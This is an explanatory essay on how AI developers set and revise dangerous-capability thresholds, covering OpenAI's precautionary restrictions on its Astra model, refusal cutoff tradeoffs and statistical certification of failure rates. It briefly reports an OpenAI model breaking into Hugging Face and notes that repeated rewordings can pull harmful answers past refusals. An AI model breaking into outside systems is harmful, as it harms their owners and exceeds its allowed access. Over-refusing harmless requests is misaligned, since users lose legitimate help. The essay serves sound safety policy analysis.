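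When tests are this uncertain, a developer can treat a model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't. OpenAI did this on 7 August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that early test results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI therefore restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning for risky actions, and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

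This works like a guard band, because the safeguards apply before the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Developers had already taken this approach to the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it was.

A precaution at the Critical level is burdensome because it interrupts development as well as delaying a release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of another kind. Many other projects involving Astra or cybersecurity remained on hold. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI's vice president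 of research and safety said that staff could not continue until training met the new requirements, however long that took. The public is also worse off if defenders have to wait for a tool that could find flaws before attackers do.

Astra wasn't the only reason for these pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also mentions that a different OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is hard to say how much of the delay the precaution alone caused.

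The precaution seems to have been justified in this case. On 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. The safeguards therefore began about three and a half weeks earlier than if the company had waited for a firm conclusion. But one case can't show how often such precautions stop harmless work.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also doesn't specify how wide the guard band should be. Ten failed attempts at the simulated network attack rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. A hundred failed attempts would rule out rates above 3%. A developer should say which success rate it wants to rule out and how confident it must be. Otherwise it might put safeguards on nearly every model, or persuade itself that a short test was enough.

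Developers have more reason to test their models well when they bear the burden of proof. If a developer must show that its model is safe, better tests can spare it unnecessary safeguards, whereas it benefits from weak tests if someone else must show that the model is dangerous. This is a good reason to put the burden on developers, even though doing so will delay some harmless models.

### Which kind of requirement fits

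A limit with a guard band suits dangerous capabilities better than a midpoint target, because a model that is more skilled at making weapons is more dangerous. Capabilities also tend to rise with each generation, so a model in the middle of a range would soon have a successor above it. If harm rises gradually, the certifier can set several limits, each with stricter safeguards, which together form a coarse graded score. OpenAI does this with its High and Critical thresholds.

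Refusals are different because a model can err either by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score, and the model refuses any request above a cutoff. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that refusing every harmless request is as bad as answering every harmful one.

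| Cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.6% | 4.0% | 14.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.4 |
| 1.75 | 4.0% | 10.6% | 14.6 |

A certifier could reasonably let developers choose to refuse any share of harmless requests between 4% and 11%, because the combined loss is only 9% higher at either end of that range than in the middle. Developers of a service for children might want more refusals than developers of a tool for security researchers.

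However, this range depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If answering harmful requests were twice as bad, the best cutoff would be about 1.27, and the loss at 1.75 would be 35% above the minimum. The certifier would also need a separate limit for the most dangerous requests, like the ℮-mark's limit on badly underfilled packages.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that small changes in phrasing switch leading models between refusing and helping with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Testing only one version of each request could therefore lead a certifier to wrongly pass or fail a model. Certifiers should test many versions and report the worst results as well as the average.

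### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a general method for certifying AI systems. First, a public authority decides what failure rate is acceptable and which inputs the certificate covers. Engineers then test random variations of those inputs and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. This separates the choice of how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it.

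For the second step, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If t is the gap between the acceptable failure rate and the observed one, and α is the chance of wrongly certifying a system that fails too often, the number of tests needed is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1%, the system fails 0.5% of its tests, and α is 5%. The gap is 0.005, so n is about 60,000. If the system never fails, 299 tests are enough, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

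| Acceptable failure rate | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if failures occur at half the acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | about 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 6 million |

Hoeffding's inequality gives cautious estimates because it holds for any distribution of results, and other methods need fewer tests when failures are rare. Even so, proving a low failure rate takes many tests. Levy and Perl admire aviation, where a critical system such as flight control must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. Proving this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aviation rules also control how engineers write and check the software.

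The method has a more serious limitation for dangerous capabilities. It measures failures from random variations, and Levy and Perl don't claim that it covers deliberate attacks. Suppose a model wrongly answers a harmful request in 1% of random rewordings. A person who tries 100 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting an answer, and one who tries 300 has a 95% chance. The certificate is therefore much better suited to an automatic braking system, like the one they use to demonstrate the method, than to a defence against criminals.

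It also can't choose the acceptable rate. Levy and Perl argue that no major AI regulation states one in measurable terms. Current laws leave much of this choice to developers. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. But the law doesn't set a shared threshold, so a developer can't be fined for missing one.

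In September 2026, California enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about organisations that verify and audit AI. An independent auditor can find out whether a developer ran enough tests and reported them honestly. But if the auditor judges the developer only against its own threshold, a vague or lenient threshold makes it easier to pass.

### Changing the threshold as models approach it

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it when a model comes close. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic thought many models already met this description when it was read literally. Anthropic said the wording didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would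 probably revise the wording.

By July, the threshold required a model to replace one of the world's leading specialists, a group of perhaps a few hundred people. This is more precise and much harder to reach. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in the same period. In April, progress had to be twice as fast as would be expected without AI's help. In July, it also had to be twice the fastest pace Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models.

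Some revisions add or split thresholds rather than raise them. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower of which covered entry-level work.

Developers have also weakened their commitments about what to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay when it has a significant lead. OpenAI's policy also lets the company adjust its requirements if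 a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase.

The argument about rivals is partly right, because one company's restraint does little if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the least careful company effectively sets the threshold for everyone. A shared minimum threshold would help only if someone could enforce it.

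OpenAI is now rewriting its policy too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company says that models are reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. That is a plausible reason for revising them, since some thresholds written before such models existed are probably wrong. But developers discover these errors just as the thresholds begin to constrain them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is fixing a mistake or loosening a rule it finds burdensome. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

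Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, which helps. Developers could also apply the old and new wording to the same model and publish both results. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should explain why it no longer needs the safeguards the old threshold required. An outside reviewer could judge that explanation before the new wording takes effect.
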